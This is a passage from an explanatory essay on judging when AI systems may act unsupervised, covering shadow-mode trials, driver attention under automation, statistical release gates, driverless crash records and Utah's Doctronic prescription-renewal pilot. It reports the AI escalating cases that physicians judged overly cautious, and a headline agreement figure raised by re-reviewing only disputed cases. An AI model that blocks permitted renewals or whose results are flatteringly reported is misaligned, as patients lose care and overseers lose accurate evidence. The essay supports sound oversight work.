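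This trial was a stronger test of patients' health than the 2025 study, but it apparently left no record of which control patients would have triggered a red alert. The researchers describe AI Consult as disabled for the control group rather than hidden. With such a record, they could have checked whether those patients were the ones whose treatment failed, and how often clinicians corrected the problem without being prompted. At the trial's average cost of four cents a patient, running the tool silently for the control group would have cost about $190.

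### Drivers who watch instead of steer

A driver whose car runs software in shadow mode has to watch the road because the driver is still steering. If the software takes over the steering, the driver must instead watch for mistakes that may be rare, and shadow driving provides no evidence of how well the driver will do that.

In a 2021 paper, Morando and colleagues at MIT studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after switching off Autopilot, in 290 instances. The drivers looked at the road less while Autopilot was on than just after they had taken over. This difference may be larger than the usual effect, because drivers who have just taken over often have a reason to look ahead. The 43 sleeping Tesla drivers mentioned earlier are evidence that attention can lapse completely, but they don't show how often this happens.

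Professional supervisors can stop paying attention too. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

Engineers could apply Penda's study design to a collision warning by running the software in every car but sounding the warning in only half. They can't hide automated steering from the driver, so to measure its effect on attention, they could make it available on randomly chosen trips and use a cabin camera to record where the driver looks.

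Drivers' growing trust in the software could cancel out an improvement in it. Suppose a first version makes ten dangerous mistakes in every 100,000 kilometres and an alert driver catches 99% of them, so that on average 0.1 get through. A second version makes only one over the same distance, but the driver has come to trust it and catches 90%, so the average is still 0.1. A shadow log could show the tenfold drop in dangerous mistakes, but the supervised car would be no safer.

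## Deciding whether the system may act

A team should write its release gate before it sees the results. Once a log is full, someone can nearly always find a threshold, a group of patients or a definition of disagreement that makes the system look ready. A hospital considering a diagnostic model might fix criteria like these in advance (the numbers are invented):

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
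| No worse than the incumbent | At most 1 percentage point more errors, with 95% confidence |
| Severe errors | None in 3,000 independent cases |
| Groups | At least 300 adjudicated cases in each of six named groups |
| Version | Model, cut-off and data preparation all locked |
| Restart | A change to any of these sends the system back to silent running |

Statisticians call the first criterion a non-inferiority test. The team chooses a margin δ, the largest increase in errors it would accept in return for benefits such as speed or lower cost. The system passes if the whole confidence interval for e_system − e_incumbent lies below δ.

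This test is stricter than asking whether the two error rates differ significantly. Suppose reviewers of a 1,000-case log find 30 cases in which only the system was wrong and 28 in which only the incumbent was. The system's error rate is 0.2 points higher, with an interval from 1.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The difference is not significant, but the system fails the test because it could be more than one point worse. With the same proportions in 10,000 cases, the interval would run from 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher, and the system would pass.

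Over 50,000 decisions a year, a one-point margin allows up to 500 extra errors. If each new version only has to come within a point of the last, five updates could make the system five points worse, so the team should keep comparing new versions with the original standard. If the incumbent is poor, the gate also needs a ceiling on the system's own error rate. The team can't estimate that rate without reviewing a sample of cases where the system and the incumbent agreed.

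The minimum number of cases required from each group often determines how long the silent period lasts. If a group makes up 2% of patients, the hospital has to run the model on about 15,000 patients to collect 300 cases from that group.

Some changes to the system don't require restarting the whole shadow-mode evaluation. If a new cut-off alters 40 of 10,000 stored proposals, reviewers can adjudicate those 40. A retrained model could produce a different proposal for any case, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

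### Weighting disagreements by severity

Counting errors treats a needless blood test and a missed heart attack as equal. To weight them, reviewers grade the harm that each wrong action could have caused, and the team multiplies each grade by a number fixed in advance. Take the earlier log of 600 disagreements, in which only the system was wrong 240 times and only the human 360 times, and add invented grades:

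| Severity | Only the system wrong | Only the human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 216 | 330 |
| Moderate | 18 | 28 |
| Severe | 6 | 2 |

With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the system's errors add up to 996 and the human's to 810, so the system does more harm by this measure despite making 120 fewer errors. If a severe error counts as 20 minor ones instead of 100, the totals become 516 and 650, and the system does less harm. The two totals are equal at a weight of about 54. Statistics alone can't settle whether the weight should be 20 or 100, and a team that sets it after seeing the table is in effect deciding whether the system or the human gets the better score.

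The weighted totals also depend heavily on eight severe errors. If the system and the human were equally likely to make each one, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen by chance nearly 30% of the time. The gate therefore needs a separate limit on severe errors that many small improvements can't offset.

### How little a clean run proves

If harmful errors occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule of thumb used earlier for shared errors. After 250 cases without a harmful error, the 95% upper bound is 1.2%. A service with that error rate would make about 1,200 harmful errors in every 100,000 cases, yet would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none in its first 250.

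The bound holds only if the cases are independent. If 250 requests come from 100 patients, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent cases, and the bound is then closer to 3%.

After one harmful error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 395 cases in total to bring it back to 1.2%. The team should count every case since it froze the version, including the failures, rather than reset the counter and wait for 250 clean cases in a row. With resets, even a system that harms 2% of patients would eventually pass, after about 7,800 cases on average.

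The RAND study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

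A carmaker with a large fleet of customers' cars can log enough miles quickly. At the rate Tesla reported for 2025, people driving its cars in North America cover 275 million miles in less than four days. But shadow software doesn't control the car, so it can't cause a crash, and the absence of fatal crashes caused by it would show nothing. Engineers would have to judge from simulations which of its proposed actions would have killed someone, and they can't do that accurately enough to measure a rate of one in 100 million miles.

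### Crashes in driverless service

Waymo runs driverless taxis, so its crash record shows what happened when the software's decisions took effect. A study of Waymo published by an insurance institute in July 2026 is evidence of this kind. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, made an earlier comparison that shows how such studies work. They counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and used Swiss Re's records to estimate how many claims human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

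| | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 |
| Bodily injury claims | 2 | 26 |

Allowing for chance, two injury claims are compatible with a long-run average of up to about seven, still far below 26. But the study was much too small to compare fatal crashes, because at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about 0.3 deaths over that distance.

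A shadow log could not have supplied these numbers. Claims arise only from actual collisions, including those that depend on how other road users respond, such as when a driver runs into the back of a taxi that braked unexpectedly. The cars also had no human driver to prevent a crash, unlike those in Tesla's figures for supervised driving.

The comparison has its own weaknesses, since Waymo chose where to operate, changed its software along the way, and may have had crashes that led to no liability claim. A more basic problem is that this evidence exists only after someone has let the cars drive, so it can't be a condition for the first driverless trip. That first decision has to rest on simulation, track tests and supervised driving. After that, a company can add cars in steps small enough to limit the harm if the earlier tests missed something, and use the crash data from each step to decide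 on the next.

### Utah's gate for prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began testing an AI system that could eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor. The state made agreement with physicians a main measure of the system's readiness. The system belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company. A patient chooses from a list of about 190 medicines for long-term conditions, answers questions and pays $4. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

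Prescribing is normally reserved for licensed professionals, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, requires Doctronic to report every month how often physicians agreed with the AI's approvals and with its denials.

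The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, clinicians review renewals soon after the AI has issued them. In phase three, they check only a random sample. The AI has to show "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but the letter gives no figure for this.

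Accounts of the phases differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes phase one as the first 250 patients and phase two as the next 1,000, with a review of every decision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the same numbers but applies them to each group of medicines. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two.

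These differences change what passing the gate establishes. If the 250 patients are spread across the whole list, there is little more than one patient per medicine, and the 1.2% bound is an average that could hide a much higher error rate for one risky drug. In phase two, reviewing 1,000 cases and finding no harmful error would lower the bound to 0.3%. Reviewing only 100 of them and finding none would give a bound of 3%, which is weaker than the bound from phase one.

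Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If the pilot counts requests instead of patients, the cases are not independent.

### The 99.2% match

Before the pilot, Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Its co-founders, Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, were among the study's authors. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

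In at least 91 visits, Doctronic and the clinician named different conditions, but their plans still counted as matching. That can be reasonable, since many minor infections call for the same rest and fluids, but it also suggests a loose definition of a match. In the Cedars-Sinai study, where the drug, dose, tests and referrals all had to agree, a different AI matched physicians in only 56.8% of visits. Experts who reviewed the Doctronic visits with different diagnoses judged the AI better in 36.1% of them, and judged the clinician better or the two equal in the rest.

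The study also tested a different task. A patient with a new sore throat can describe most of what matters, but the danger of renewing a heart drug may show up only in a blood test.

### The five-month figures

In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged the escalation appropriate in 69% of them and overly cautious in 31%.

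Calculating overall agreement from these percentages takes three assumptions: that a physician who wanted more information would not have renewed yet, that one who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed, and that physicians reviewed every case of both kinds. For every 1,000 cases, this gives:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 655 | 65 |
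| **AI escalated** | 87 | 193 |

The two agreed in 848 of 1,000 cases, or about 85%. Since both favoured renewal nearly three-quarters of the time, they would have agreed in about 61% of cases by chance, and kappa is about 0.6.

The right-hand column matters most for safety. Physicians would have held back 258 renewals, and the AI recommended 65 of these, about a quarter. The headline figure of 91% doesn't show this rate because it covers only the cases in which the AI recommended renewal.

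### How 91% became 97%

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the case when the first asked for more information, and 97% is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of the two found appropriate. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

This is discrepant analysis again, in which reviewers re-examine only the disagreements, so the score can only rise. If second physicians had also reviewed the undisputed renewals and objected to, say, 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of all the recommended renewals.

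The state's better argument is that physicians differ among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible benchmark for a decision that depends on judgement, since it would be unfair to expect the AI to match every physician. But agreement doesn't show that a decision is correct, because two physicians who read the same incomplete history can both approve a renewal that a blood test would have ruled out.

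The physicians in these figures worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation and the history it had collected. They may have approved some renewals because the AI recommended them (automation bias), and they could easily have missed anything it failed to ask about. Phase one was therefore an advisory trial, not a silent one. Its figures show how often the company's physicians accepted the AI's work, but not how often they would have reached the same decision on their own. The state could measure this by having physicians take the history and decide on a random share of requests without seeing the AI's output.

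In phase one, physicians can stop renewals they consider unsafe before anyone takes the medicine. This protects patients, but it also limits what a lack of reported injuries can show, because patients are never exposed to the AI's unsupervised decisions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. But the contract requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, and a patient who ends up in hospital two months later might not tell the company.

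Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to grade the severity of its disagreements with physicians. The cases it had reported by then ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Severity grades are more useful than an agreement rate alone, although the company was grading its own system.

### The objections and the state's reply

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and check for side effects or drug interactions. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it was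 a doctor. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board with concerns about the pilot and urged it to press for strong safeguards to protect patients and preserve physicians' oversight.

Other critics focused on the evidence. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) objected in March that little was known about the system's performance before launch and that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, noted that public documents do not show that the AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list, such as the thyroid medicine levothyroxine, require blood tests to be used safely.

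The state refused to suspend the pilot. It argued mainly that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so patients were receiving the usual standard of care. Officials added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI had to pass complex cases to a physician, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. These points respond well to the charge that phase one was dangerous, but they don't show that its agreement rates are enough to justify phases two and three.

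In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended the pilot's handling of medical records by weighing the advantages of seeing a patient's existing record against the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. If clinicians often renew a drug without opening the full record, it may be unfair to hold the AI to a higher standard. But a clinician who has treated the patient for years may remember what the record would show. The state's slides later listed changes to the pilot, including stronger record requirements, outside checks of the reported data and the removal of one drug.

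There was also no sign of a commitment to keep the system fixed. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and Pavelle hoped to add medicines. In the five-month figures, physicians agreed with more than two of the AI's escalations for every one they thought it should have renewed. A looser rule could therefore renew some of the cases the AI had been right to escalate, and the old 91% would not describe the new version. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which the vendor may be able to change a system substantially after an organization has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the system faced at the start.

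### The pilot in late 2026

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced a move to phase two since. The contract ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still operating in December, so the state has presumably extended it.

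An investigation by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, published in October by the radio station KUER, was less favorable to the AI than the agreement rates were. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of it, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the AI recommending renewal in 72% of cases. The published percentages may cover only the requests that reached a recommendation.

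The independent evaluation had also begun by November, with ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, reviewing the company's figures for the state. In 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns, both reviewing physicians had disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals the AI completed, they make up more than 2% of that total. The disagreements don't mean anyone was harmed, and Doctronic says there were no adverse events. But the 3/n rule requires a run without such disagreements, and applying a gate with a limit on severe errors would require knowing how many of the 13 were severe.

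Utah meanwhile expanded the programme with three new pilots that could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A first prescription is a harder test than a renewal because no doctor has already chosen the drug.

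On 24 November, the state's AI office published a draft law that would define "meaningful review". A licensed professional would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it took effect, with the power to change it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or reviewing with too little time or information would not count. By that definition, phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot involve no meaningful review. Phase one would qualify only if its physicians had enough information to judge each case. Systems that act without such review could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and the agreement could not waive malpractice liability.

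### What federal and international regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state is therefore largely responsible for deciding whether the system may act.

For the diagnostic software it reviews, the FDA has long accepted studies that compare a program's output with a reference standard on stored cases. A silent trial with independent adjudication could supply the same kind of evidence from live cases. A log that records only agreement with usual care would be weaker evidence for an application.

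The FDA also has a formal version of a restart rule. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to an AI device, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. One of those tests could be running the updated version in shadow beside the current one. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, but any other change may need one.

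The UN's vehicle regulators developed an assessment method for automated driving that combines simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring after release. Shadow recordings could help with several of these, for example by supplying rare scenes for a simulator or showing whether its simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. They can't replace the track and road tests, because in those the software controls the car. The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system relied on drives in which the software steered. Neither the FDA nor the UN's regulators appear to have set a rate of agreement with humans that would by itself allow a system to act.
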